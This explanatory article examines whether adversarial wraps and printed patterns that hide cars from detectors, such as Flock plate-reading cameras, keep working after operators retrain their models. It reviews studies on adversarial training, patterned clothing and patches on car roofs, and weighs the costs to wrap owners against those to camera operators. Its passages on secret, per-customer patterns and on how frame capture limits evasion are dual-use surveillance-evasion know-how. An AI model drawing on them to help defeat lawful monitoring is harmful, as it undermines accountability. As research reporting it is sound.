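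A false alert can occur even when the software reads every character correctly. Flock also sends alerts for partial matches, because police sometimes have only part of a number, according to an explanation quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). The list of wanted plates can also be out of date, and the Roseville Police Department requires dispatchers to ask the agency that listed a plate whether it is still wanted. Whatever their cause, false alerts can affect many people. In Los Angeles, an audit found that police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*.

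Plate readers misread plates for many ordinary reasons. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) lists motion blur, low-light noise, dirt, partly hidden plates and differences in plate design among the effects found in real pictures, and all of these can also affect pictures of a car with an adversarial rim.

A single misread can't prove that a pattern worked. Suppose a camera misreads a plain plate on one pass in ten. If the owner adds a useless pattern, the camera will still misread the plate on three or more of the next ten passes about 7% of the time, even if the light, speed and dirt stay the same. Three misreads in ten passes therefore wouldn't show that a pattern had tripled the error rate.

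A fair test compares the same plate with and without the pattern, using the same camera in the same conditions, and preferably adds an ordinary border as a second control. The Texas pair made the first of these comparisons. Because their reader often failed on the plain plate, they reported the fall in correct readings instead of counting failures. Drivers usually can't make this comparison, because the reader's output goes to the operator. If no toll bill arrives, the camera may have misread the plate or been switched off.

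## Why does a known pattern usually stop working after retraining?

The operator can review the detector's pictures, which the driver can't see. If someone finds a wrapped car that the detector missed, the developer can add the picture to the training data, but the driver can't change the printed pattern. In the closest published test, training on 120 patterned pictures raised a detector's average precision (AP) on one pattern from 26% to 88%.

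That test used pictures of people, with the pattern pasted on digitally. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a detector is retrained on photographs of a fully wrapped car and then tested on new photographs of the same car. Zhou and colleagues recommend training on camouflaged cars. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) suggests using simulated vehicles with random surface patterns, but leaves this for future work. The closest physical test on vehicles, from 2026, used printed patches on car roofs.

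### From a missed car to a new model

A missed car may leave no record, so somebody has to notice the miss another way. The software may read a plate with no vehicle box around it, or a tracker may lose a car for a few frames and then find it again. A second detector may report a car where the first reported nothing. Sometimes the owner publicises the wrap. Swearingen's Yaris, for example, appeared in a public video that Flock's engineers could watch.

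The developer then retrieves the picture and the frames before and after it, and a person draws a box around the car. This is quick because people can still recognize the car.

Labelling every car in the picture makes sense because a pattern on one car may also affect whether its neighbours are detected. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *CCA*, painted one simulated car to make detectors miss the unpainted cars around it. The effect was small: at locations not used to compute the pattern, YOLOv3 drew a well-placed box in 60.5% of cases, compared with 61.8% when the painted car had a random pattern. They also computed a pattern to make the neighbouring cars easier to detect, which they describe as enhancing the detector. They changed only the paint and never retrained a detector, so the study is not evidence about retraining.

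A picture of one car on one street is a narrow sample, so the developer makes variants with software, which can change the light and weather or paste the pattern onto other cars. Training on pasted patterns can prepare a detector for printed ones, as Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) found with *APRICOT*, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. These patches make detectors report objects that aren't there, rather than hiding real ones.

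APRICOT has no training set, so Braunegg and colleagues pasted adversarial patches into ordinary pictures and trained a detector to find them. It found APRICOT's printed patches with an AP50 of 94.3%. A version trained on patches of random noise reached 93.6%, which suggests that both had mostly learned to spot conspicuous squares and circles. The team warns that such a detector may fail on new kinds of attack. But an operator could still use one to flag suspicious pictures for a person to check.

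Next, the developer updates the model, usually by training it further on a mix of old and new pictures. Finally, the developer tests it on pictures kept out of the training. These should show the wrap on other days and from other cameras, as well as ordinary traffic and any patterns from earlier rounds. If all the pictures of the wrap come from one drive, a good result may only show that the detector has learned that street.

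Retraining works well against printed wraps. Someone attacking a video feed digitally can change the pattern for every frame, but a wrap's pattern stays the same until the owner pays for a new wrap. Every drive past a camera also supplies more training examples. A car that passes five cameras twice a day produces 120 pictures in 12 days, if the system saves them.

### Training on one pattern or on the worst one

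Training adjusts the detector's internal values, written θ, to reduce a loss L. The loss is large when the detector misses a car and small when it finds one with high confidence. Let x be a picture of a plain car, and x + δ the same picture with pattern δ on the car. Ordinary retraining on a known pattern δ₀ solves this problem:

minimise over θ: average of [(1 − p) × L(θ, x) + p × L(θ, x + δ₀)]

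The average covers all the training pictures of cars, and p is the share of them that show the pattern. Since δ₀ never changes, teaching the detector to recognise cars with the pattern is much like teaching it to recognise a new model of van.

Adversarial training replaces the known pattern with a search for the worst one:

minimise over θ: maximum over δ of the average of L(θ, x + δ)

The maximum is the allowed pattern that does the most damage to the current detector. When θ changes, a different pattern may become the worst, so the developer has to search again. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) did this in alternating rounds for a person detector, computing new patches against each of four successive models. *IPG* (2025) describes computing a new patch at every training step as impractical for object detection, because a patch can go in so many places.

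The two objectives are related by a simple inequality. For any detector, and any known pattern in the allowed set:

average loss on δ₀ ≤ maximum over δ of the average loss

A detector that can handle the worst allowed pattern can also handle the known one. The reverse is not necessarily true, and *IPG* warns that training on patches can make a model robust only to those patches. But an operator who faces a single printed wrap only needs the detector to handle that wrap, which is an easier goal.

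### An invented detector with two cues

Suppose a detector uses only two cues, shape (s) and texture (t), each running from −1 for "nothing like a car" to 1 for "just like a car". It calculates

score = 2s + 3t − 1.5

and reports a car if the score is above zero. A plain car has s = 1 and t = 1, so it scores 3.5. A wrap leaves the shape alone but changes the texture cue to −1. The wrapped car scores 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5, and the detector misses it.

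To see what retraining does, convert the score to a confidence between 0 and 1 with the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The plain car's confidence is 0.97 and the wrapped car's is 0.08. In each training step, a picture of a car changes each cue's weight in proportion to (1 − confidence) × cue. For the wrapped car, that is +0.92 for shape and −0.92 for texture. The plain car adds only 0.03 to each, because the detector already recognises it. The weight on shape therefore rises and the weight on texture falls. (The constant, −1.5, would also change in practice, but the example keeps it fixed.)

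After many such steps, suppose the formula is

score = 4s + 0.5t − 1.5

The wrapped car now scores 4 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2, and the detector finds it. The table also includes two other objects to show the possible downsides of the change.

| Object | Shape, texture | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 1, 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Wrapped car | 1, −1 | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Plain car with its outline hidden by a van | 0, 1 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
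| Rubbish skip | 0.6, −1 | −3.3 | 0.4 |

The retrained detector misses the partly hidden car and reports the skip as a car. To prevent these errors, a developer would need pictures of both in the training data. Even then, with only two cues, there may be no formula that classifies every picture correctly. Real detectors use many more cues, so retraining can adjust them in more ways.

The example also shows why the share p matters. The loss for a car is log(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.03 for the plain car and 2.58 for the wrapped one before retraining. If one training picture in 10,000 shows the wrap, it adds only about 0.0003 to the average loss, so it has little effect on training. If the developer repeats the wrapped pictures until they make up a tenth of the total, they add 0.26, about ten times as much as all the plain cars combined.

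The example is too simple in one respect. Its wrap already sets texture to the lowest possible value, so the known pattern is also the worst one, and the two objectives give the same result. In a real detector, a pattern disturbs only one of a vast number of combinations of cues, and retraining on it may not protect the detector against patterns that disturb other combinations.

### Retraining on one pattern

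The test with 120 pictures comes from *DOEPatch* (2023), a study of patches that hide people from detectors. The researchers pasted a patch onto the pictures, added them to the detector's original training data, retrained the detector and tested it on 180 pictures. They repeated this with other patches. The table gives AP for the original YOLOv3 and two retrained versions. A and B are two of the study's own patches, and C is an older one.

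| Test pictures | Original | Retrained on A | Retrained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 89.25% | 92.18% | 93.18% |
| Patch A | 26.17% | 87.84% | 59.47% |
| Patch B | 42.25% | 66.51% | 90.26% |
| Patch C | 86.22% | 82.91% | 76.48% |

Each retrained version found people wearing the patch it was retrained on about as well as the original found people with no patch. (The gain on patch A is 64.67 points in the paper's text but 61.67 in its table.) Faster R-CNN, a different kind of detector, improved from 64.82% to 87.50% on patch A after the same retraining.

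The study has no version retrained on 120 pictures without a patch, so some of the gain may come from extra training on this collection of photographs. That could also explain why both versions improved on people with no patch. The version retrained on B is a rough control, because it had the same amount of extra training but without patch A. It gained 33 points on A. The version retrained on A gained 28 points more, and that difference seems to depend on having trained on A itself.

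Patch C had barely affected the original detector, yet both retrained versions did worse on it. Retraining on one pattern can therefore make a detector slightly more vulnerable to another. The developers added their patches digitally, so printing, camera lenses and bad weather had not altered them. A detector would probably need more varied pictures to learn a real wrap equally well.

Retraining on a larger collection of patterns can help. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, made 94,000 pictures with 94 types of patch, again for detecting people. When they retrained existing defences on these pictures, AP50 rose by an average of 15.09 points, and they report that the defences also improved against attacks left out of the training. Many of these defences are separate programs that find a patch and cover it before the detector runs,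 so the gain does not show how much a detector would improve if it were trained on the pictures directly.

### Patterned clothing and a detector that had never seen it

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on recorded videos of people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing. Clothing resembles a vehicle wrap more than a patch does, because the pattern covers most of the surface and bends with it. For each kind, the test used 192 frames from six videos, which showed three people indoors and outdoors.

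Their own method separates a picture into coarse and fine detail, blurs any area with unusually strong contrast, and passes the result to a detector. They tried it with an ordinary Faster R-CNN and an adversarially trained one. The table gives AP50.

| Defence | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 5.94% |
| Blurring alone | 85.94% | 18.95% |
| Adversarial training alone | 99.01% | 100% |
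| Both | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training took the detector from near-total failure to near-perfect detection, although the detector had never trained on either kind of clothing. It had trained on pictures with faint noise spread over the whole image, which changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. A bold print changes colour values by much more than that, so the inequality above gives no guarantee for it.

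Training against noise may have made the detector rely less on fine texture, as in the two-cue example. The patterns also may not have transferred, because their designers computed them against undefended versions of Faster R-CNN, and any model trained differently enough might have resisted them. This second explanation is somewhat less likely, since most patches in the invisibility-cloak study kept their effect on separately trained copies of a detector.

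The high scores apply only to fixed attacks. When Zhang and colleagues computed new patterns against the adversarially trained detector and tested them on computer-generated pictures, the detector's AP50 was 29.08% against AdvTexture and 39.59% against AdvCaT.

### Altered plate characters

Retraining has also worked on plate readers, at least for single characters. Shrestha, Khakurel and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks*, cut 1,057 pictures of characters from photographs of Nepalese number plates. They trained a network that read 99.5% of such characters correctly, then digitally added lines and round spots to find marks that made it misread each character. The network read only 24.06% of the resulting set correctly. EasyOCR, an open-source reader that was not used to choose the marks, read 29.2% correctly.

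The team retrained the network on equal numbers of plain characters and characters with randomly placed lines and spots. The retrained network read 99.74% of the altered set correctly. The random marks were the same general type as those in the test, but the team had not aimed them at the network's weak points.

This result is probably inflated, because the training pictures and the altered test set both came from the same 1,057 characters. The network had therefore already seen a clean version of every character in the test. A fairer test would use plates from other vehicles, printed marks and a roadside camera.

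Shrestha and colleagues also searched for new marks that would fool the retrained network. Vertical lines succeeded 21.95% of the time, horizontal lines 56.09% and round spots 63.41%, compared with about 76% for each before retraining. The network was still easy to fool with new marks, even though it could identify nearly every character in a fixed test set.

### Printed patches on car roofs

The best physical evidence on vehicles comes from Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*. They put printed patches on car roofs and used a fixed camera looking down on a side street. The patch was computed against a version of YOLOv3 trained on aerial pictures of cars, but not on pictures of this street.

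The team then trained that detector further on 780 labelled pictures from the camera, none showing the attack patch. In the ordinary version of this training, they added copies of each picture with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light. In their own version, they also put patches of random coloured noise on the cars and, for part of the training, blacked out everything except the cars. The table gives the detector's average confidence for each car. A detector typically needs a confidence of at least 0.50 to report a car.

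| Training on the street's pictures | Plain cars | Attack patch pasted on | Attack patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary, with weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| With random patches and blacked-out backgrounds | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training on the street's pictures recovered part of the detector's lost confidence, even though the pictures included no patches. Most of the recovery seems to have come from the weather variants of those pictures. Without them, confidence with the pasted patch rose only from 0.14 to 0.18. In a second test, on 541 drone pictures of a car park, ordinary training raised it from 0.04 to 0.55. A routine update can therefore weaken a pattern before anyone notices the pattern.

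But the average for the printed patch on the street stayed below 0.50 until the team added random patches and blacked out the backgrounds. As with the patterned clothing, the detector learned from general examples, not from the pattern in the test. Adding pictures of the actual patch would presumably have helped more. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but with so few pictures it was highly unstable and gave poor results.

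AP alone would have been misleading here too. After ordinary training, AP was 0.99 with the pasted patch, but average confidence was only 0.36.

A roof patch seen from above is easier to study than a wrap seen from the roadside, because every picture shows the whole patch and most of the car against much the same background. The results support the idea that training can undo a printed pattern's effect on a vehicle, but they don't show how many pictures it would take to do this for a full wrap.

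### When retraining fails

Retraining doesn't start until someone notices the misses. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a camera each day, the wrapped car passes twice, and a motion sensor saves a picture of every vehicle. Staff who check 100 random pictures a day would take an average of about 50 days to find the wrap. If they check only pictures that two detectors disagree on, they might find it on the first day. But if Flock's cameras save only confident detections, as Swearingen says, a fully successful wrap would leave no pictures to label, and the developer would have to learn about it from a neighbouring camera, a news report or its own test.

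A developer may also have too few examples. Cameras record plenty of video, but Wang and colleagues point out that labelled pictures are scarce, because each site has its own camera height, angle and light, and somebody has to label its pictures by hand. Ten shots of one wrapped car at one junction are nearly identical. Adding copies edited to change the weather helps, but they can't show a side of the car that the camera never recorded.

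Even with enough pictures, an update takes time. *PAD* (2024) criticises retraining-based defences for needing significant resources whenever a new attack appears. If a developer releases a new model twice a year, a wrap that first appears just after a release could work for six months or more. The delay protects the driver less if the system has kept the pictures, because the operator can run the new model on them and find the car's earlier trips.

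Retraining a detector only on new examples may also make it worse at tasks it had already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained only on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds. The detector began to report cars all over ordinary pictures, apparently because it had learned to treat anything that wasn't black as a car. AP on plain cars fell from 1.00 to 0.64, then returned to 1.00 when the team mixed the original pictures back in. The mix also needs patterns from earlier rounds, or an old wrap may start working again.

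Retraining may still lower a detector's confidence on ordinary cars. In pictures with motion blur, average confidence for plain cars was 0.95 after ordinary training but only 0.65 after training with random patches and blacked-out backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues found a severe trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy in YOLOv8. Even after they changed part of its design to reduce the trade-off, the adversarially trained version had an AP50 of only 66.25% on ordinary pictures of people, compared with 95.96% for Faster R-CNN.

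Because wrapped cars are rare, even a small loss of accuracy on other cars can outweigh the benefit of retraining. At the hypothetical camera, retraining might let the system detect the wrapped car on both of its daily passes. But if it also raised the miss rate for other cars by a tenth of a percentage point, the system would miss ten more of them every day. An operator who has seen only one wrap might reasonably decide not to retrain the detector.

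## Can new patterns defeat a retrained detector?

New patterns can often defeat a retrained detector if their designer can inspect it. In a 2025 test with printed clothing, an adversarially trained detector missed the wearer in 5% of video frames when researchers had designed the pattern for an undefended detector, and in 77% when they had designed it for the adversarially trained one. Drivers rarely have such access, and the best training methods make new patterns much less effective than they are against ordinary detectors.

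### Patched or robust?

A vendor may announce that its retrained detector now finds cars with a certain wrap. A few hundred photographs can test that claim because it covers only one pattern. A claim that the detector is robust covers every pattern someone might print, including those nobody has computed yet.

A developer cannot train a detector on every possible pattern. A wrap made of 1,000 squares, each in one of eight colours, has 8^1000 possible designs, a number with 904 digits. Robustness therefore depends on how well the detector generalises from the tiny fraction it was trained on.

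In an early experiment on image classifiers, new patterns still fooled a retrained network most of the time. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed faint patterns that each worked on almost any photograph. One of them made the network VGG-F change its label for 93.7% of test pictures. The team then computed ten such patterns, added one to each of about half the training pictures, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new pattern computed against the retrained network still changed the label for 76.2% of pictures. Repeating the procedure raised that figure to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

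These figures are for new patterns only. They show that the retrained network was not robust, but the paper gives no success rate for the ten old patterns after retraining, so it is unclear how well the network resisted those. The paper suggests that other patterns still worked because effective patterns can differ widely. The five patterns the team computed for another network had little in common, and no pair scored above 0.1 on a similarity scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

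That experiment used digital noise patterns that stayed fixed during each round of training. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on detectors. They trained YOLOv3 further on pictures altered by different attacks, then tested each version against all the attacks. The table gives mean AP across all object classes. The "shared noise" attack adds the same noise to every picture, so it is the closest of the three to a fixed printed pattern.

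| Extra training on | Plain pictures | Shared noise | Mislabelling attack | Mixed-error attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures | 75.8% | 63.9% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| Shared noise | 74.1% | 73.0% | 36.2% | 27.3% |
| Mislabelling attack | 68.7% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| Mixed-error attack | 73.5% | 65.4% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| Mislabelling (25%) and mixed-error (75%) | 73.0% | 67.4% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

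After training on the shared noise, the detector handled that noise almost as well as plain pictures, so the developer could reasonably have considered it patched. But it scored only 27.3% against the mixed-error attack. Training on two attacks together worked much better. It protected the detector from each attack nearly as well as training on that attack alone, though it lowered the detector's score on plain pictures by 2.8 points.

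Unlike a paint job, all three attacks change the whole digital picture. The team also seems to have computed the test pictures against the original detector. Attacks computed against the retrained versions would probably have lowered these scores.

### PBCAT: small patches and faint noise

A wrap covers much more of an object than the patches most defences were designed to stop. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of adversarial training that would also help against such large patterns. They trained their detectors on COCO, whose 80 classes include cars, but tested them mainly on people, the usual target of physical attacks.

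During training, each object in a picture has an even chance of getting a small patch at a random place inside its box. (If the place were fixed, the detector could learn to use the patch to find the box.) The software divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. It also adds noise to the whole picture, changing each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. As the detector learns, the software keeps updating both the patch and the noise. In the notation of the previous section, the training tries to solve this problem:

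minimise over θ: average of [maximum over p and g of L(θ, x + p + g)]

Here p is the patch and g is the noise. Each picture gets its own worst pattern, whereas a wrap has to use one pattern for all pictures. That makes the training harsher than it needs to be, because for any set of allowed patterns:

maximum over δ of the average loss ≤ average of the maximum loss over δ

A detector that can handle a separate pattern for every picture can also handle any single pattern from the same set. This doesn't guarantee protection against a wrap, because the training software only approximates the most damaging pattern for each picture, and a large, bold print is outside the set. Only tests can show whether the training also works against wraps.

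The next table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN after different kinds of training. The attacker had full access to each trained detector and computed the pattern against it. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are the two adversarial clothing patterns from the previous section, here on computer-generated people. The noise-only detector comes from earlier work that used a similar training recipe.

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
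|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Small patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Noise and whole patches | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Noise and selected squares (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Small patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing. Adding whole patches to the noise even seems to have made the detector weaker against clothing than noise alone did, so the choice of squares matters a great deal. With it, PBCAT scored 29.7 points more than the best earlier defence against AdvTexture and 16.8 points more against AdvCaT. (Two of the paper's other tables give 63.3% for AdvTexture instead of 60.2%, without explaining the difference.)

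Despite these large gains, the new patterns still lowered the detector's AP50 by 32 to 36 points from the 92.5% it scored on the same computer-generated people in ordinary clothes.

Li and colleagues found that training on larger patches, which might be expected to prepare a detector for clothing or wraps, made it less robust. When they doubled the width of the training patches, AP50 fell from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture and from 78.3% to 63.4% against an ordinary patch. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because this comparison used 16 squares per patch.) The detector also learned slowly, and they call the combined effect a training collapse. They suspect that the model had too little capacity, and that a large patch destroyed so much of the object that there was little left to learn from. The faint noise avoids this because it covers everything but leaves the object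 recognisable.

A wrap may be easier to train on than a large pasted square, since it leaves the car's outline and wheels visible. This is a guess, because the study did not train on full-coverage camouflage for vehicles.

On ordinary pictures of people, PBCAT slightly lowered accuracy (AP50) for real photographs, from 96.2% to 95.4%, and raised it for computer-generated images, from 86.4% to 92.5%. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for noise alone.

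The method also needs a starting network that has already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because they had no such network for it, so an operator who uses YOLO would have to train one first. Results also varied across other detector designs. Against AdvTexture, PBCAT brought FCOS to 55.1%, but the transformer-based DN-DETR to only 16.8%.

Patterns made without access to the trained detector did much worse. Two kinds of patch made for the ordinary Faster R-CNN lowered its AP50 to 31.7% and 54.4%, while the PBCAT version scored 90.9% and 86.3% on the same patches. A driver is in roughly this position if the operator has updated the detector since the wrap was made.

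### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine existing defences against printed shirts and trousers. Eight were filters or other additions to an ordinary Faster R-CNN, mostly designed to find or suppress small patches. The ninth was a Faster R-CNN adversarially trained on faint noise. They did not test PBCAT.

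The team made several sets of clothes, including one against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector, and one against three detectors together. Two actors turned in circles in front of a camera. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer, at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the trained detector | Clothes made for three detectors |
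|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| With a filter that limits unusually strong internal signals | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |

All the percentages fit a total of 128 frames, so 5.47% would be 7 misses and 76.56% would be 98. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even though neighbouring frames look alike. The adversarially trained detector could handle the old pattern but had a serious weakness that a new one could exploit. In the spectral-decomposition study, the adversarially trained detector also did far worse against new clothing patterns than against old ones.

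The clothes made for the trained detector also worked less well on the undefended one. A wrap has a similar problem if some of the cameras it passes run new software and others run old. The third set largely avoided this loss. All nine defended detectors, including seven that the team had not used to compute the pattern, missed its wearer at least 64.84% of the time.

The defeat of nine defences is weaker evidence than it may sound. Two of them, SAC and NAPGuard, gave exactly the same results as the undefended detector for every set of clothes, so they apparently did nothing. Both look for patches, and neither seems to have recognised a full outfit as one. Another two failed more than 90% of the time even against clothes made for the undefended detector. The seven also shared the same underlying Faster R-CNN, so it is much less surprising that one pattern worked on all of them.

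The study does raise a doubt about PBCAT's scores. Both papers tested the noise-trained Faster R-CNN from the same earlier work. It scored 30.5% and 39.6% against the two known clothing attacks in Li and colleagues' tests, but only 5.97% in Zhang and colleagues' digital test, where the pattern did not have to look like ordinary camouflage or repeat like a tile. The two teams also prepared their pictures differently, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, PBCAT might score well below 56% to 60% against a pattern with so few restrictions.

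Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually get weaker in print, but Zhang and colleagues found an exception. A filter called Jedi did best of the nine defenses against the third pattern in the digital test, yet the detector using it missed the wearer in 87.50% of frames with real clothes. Zhang and colleagues think Jedi's good digital result depended on unrealistic rendering. Li and colleagues also tested PBCAT on four videos of real clothing and report that it found the wearer in most frames, but those clothes were designed before PBCAT existed.

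### Costs and information

The researchers who beat defended detectors could inspect at least some of them. This let them refine a pattern using the detector's scores before printing it, which the owner of a wrapped car normally can't do.

| | Owner of the wrap | Camera operator |
|---|---|---|
| Has to notice | That the camera has begun to detect the car | That the camera has missed the car |
| Cost of a change | New film and fitting for every car | Labelling, training and testing, shared by all cameras |
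| Checking a change | Drive past a camera, usually without seeing the result | Run the new model on stored pictures |
| Main difficulty | The new pattern has to work on an unknown detector | The update must not reduce accuracy on other traffic |

A full wrap costs around $2,000, according to a study of overhead images by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues. Training a detector with PBCAT took 352 GPU-hours, which would cost about $350 at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, though paying staff to label pictures and test the new model would cost much more. The operator can send one update to thousands of cameras, while each vehicle owner has to pay for a new wrap.

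The value of a wrap also depends on how often the operator updates the software. If a $2,000 wrap works perfectly until an update defeats it after 180 days, it costs about $11 per day. If the update comes after 30 days, it costs about $67 per day. Frequent updates could make wraps impractical even if a new pattern could always beat the latest detector.

Testing is also harder for the attacker. Lian and colleagues describe real-world tests of physical attacks as slow and expensive, and note that no two pictures taken outdoors are identical. An operator checking an update can avoid this problem by running the old and new models on the same stored photographs.

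The operator is also at a disadvantage because it has to handle any pattern that turns up, while a driver needs only one that works. And the operator may never notice that its detector missed a car.

Attackers are also getting better at making patterns for detectors they can't inspect. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a single camouflage pattern, printed on a 1:18 scale model vehicle, succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three groups of detectors. Such a pattern could help a driver who doesn't know which detector a camera uses. The pattern was made for an SUV and also worked on a simulated sports car and minibus. But the detectors had not been retrained on camouflage, so the pattern's effect after retraining is unknown.

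### What secrecy can buy

Swearingen, whose wrapped Toyota passed the Flock camera at Def Con, says his software now produces new patterns every minute, according to TechSpot. But a car can wear only one at a time, and each has to be printed, fitted and tested on a real camera. Producing patterns faster helps only if the software can also predict which will work on the camera's detector.

In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen calls beating one model "a solved problem for me" and says he is now looking for one pattern that works across many, which he seems to regard as the harder problem. He keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them. Each garment in his first clothing line is to have a pattern made for one person.

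Keeping a pattern secret can prevent a vendor from preparing for it. If the vendor first encounters the pattern on the road, the driver can use it until the next update, and possibly longer if nobody notices the car. Making a different pattern for each customer also helps, because an operator who finds one does not automatically have the rest, and each is less worth patching than a design sold to thousands of people.

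Once the car is on the road, though, every camera it passes can photograph the pattern, so the operator doesn't need Swearingen's original file to retrain its detector. The photographs are better training material in some ways, since they already include the effects of the printer, the light and the lens. The car is also conspicuous, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) joked that the Yaris would be easy to pick out of a line-up of a million cars.

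A vendor can also prepare without seeing any of the secret patterns. It has full access to its own detector, so it can compute patterns against that detector and train on them, as Li and colleagues did with PBCAT. This training will also help against Swearingen's patterns if his software tends to find the same weaknesses. Otherwise, secrecy will protect his patterns for longer.

Patterns made by one program may also share a recognisable style. IQT's *The promises and perils of adversarial camouflage* describes a detector trained to find ten published patches in aerial pictures of aircraft. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999 out of 1. This shows that software can easily spot known patches, but it doesn't show that software would spot a secret one. SAC and NAPGuard failed on adversarial clothing, which suggests that a program trained on small patches may miss a full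 wrap, so a vendor would probably need examples of wraps to train on.

Secrecy makes it harder for the customer to judge the product. Security expert Bruce Schneier warns in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that even properly tested clothing may stop working when a new version of the facial recognition software comes out. The buyer of a secret wrap pattern would have the same problem and might drive for months without learning that the pattern had stopped working.

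### Will the contest ever end?

New patterns can probably defeat a retrained detector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that repeating their training brought no further improvement. New clothing patterns also defeated a detector that had easily handled the old ones. According to Li and colleagues, defences with a mathematical guarantee still run slowly and work only against very small changes to a picture. Without a guarantee, a developer can't rule out that somebody will find another pattern that defeats the detector.

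But new patterns work less well against some retrained detectors. Against AdvTexture patterns computed afresh each time, Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 0.2% with ordinary training, 30.5% with faint noise and 60.2% with PBCAT. Winter and colleagues found that training on a mixture of attacks protected more broadly than training on any single one. The failed retraining of 2016 used only ten fixed patterns per round, so it is weak evidence of what varied training can achieve.

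Newer detector designs may also help. In Winter and colleagues' tests on detectors without special training, the most effective attack reduced the mean AP of six detectors by 67% to 99%. DINO, a recent transformer-based model, lost only 15% to 40%. However, the attack was not computed against DINO itself, and might do more damage if it were.

A film can't change a car's wheels or outline, so training can teach a detector to rely more on those, as in the earlier two-cue example. This is also a physical reason to expect progress on vehicles, although real detectors can't separate shape from texture as neatly as in that example.

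For wraps, the second view seems more likely to hold in practice. Even if new patterns can always be found, an owner has to pay for each one and usually can't inspect the detector it's meant to fool. The evidence is indirect, since most of it comes from people and digital pictures. A better test would be to train a detector on many wraps, compute a new wrap to fool it, print that wrap for a real car, and repeat the process several times. If varied training limits what a surface pattern can do, each new wrap should raise the miss rate by less than the one before.

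## What else limits these attacks in deployed camera systems?

A pattern that evades the latest detector in most pictures can still fail on the road, because a deployed camera usually takes several pictures of each car and one detection may be enough to record it. The car also passes other cameras, and police can search the records by a car's appearance. Attacks have done much worse against whole systems than against single pictures, though the best tests involve self-driving software and drones, not plate readers.

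### From a missed frame to a missed car

YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17% of photographs. Suppose a roadside camera with the same miss rate takes five frames of each passing car, and records the car if the detector finds it in any of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the car in all five frames would be

0.17^5 ≈ 0.00014

or about one pass in 7,000.

Frames of the same car are not independent, however. They are a fraction of a second apart and show the car in the same light from nearly the same angle, so whatever hid it in the first frame will probably hide it in the second. Suppose one pass in ten is hard for the detector, perhaps because of low sun, and it misses the car in 90% of the frames on those passes. To keep the overall miss rate at 17%, it must miss about 8.9% of the frames on the other passes. The chance of missing all five frames is then

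0.1 × 0.9^5 + 0.9 × 0.089^5 ≈ 0.059

or about one pass in 17, roughly 400 times the first figure. More generally, if the miss rate q varies from pass to pass:

average of q^5 ≥ (average of q)^5

If all five frames always agreed, the camera would miss the car on 17% of passes. The true rate is probably between 0.014% and 17%, but photographs of a parked car can't narrow that range. A driver who passes the same camera at the same time every day may also get a similar result each time.

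The rule for combining frames also matters, because some trackers count an object as real only after detecting it in several consecutive frames. If the tracker required three consecutive detections and misses were independent, the five-frame camera would fail to record the car on 23% of passes, which is higher than its miss rate on a single frame. With ten frames, it would fail on 2.7% of passes.

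### More cameras and other sensors

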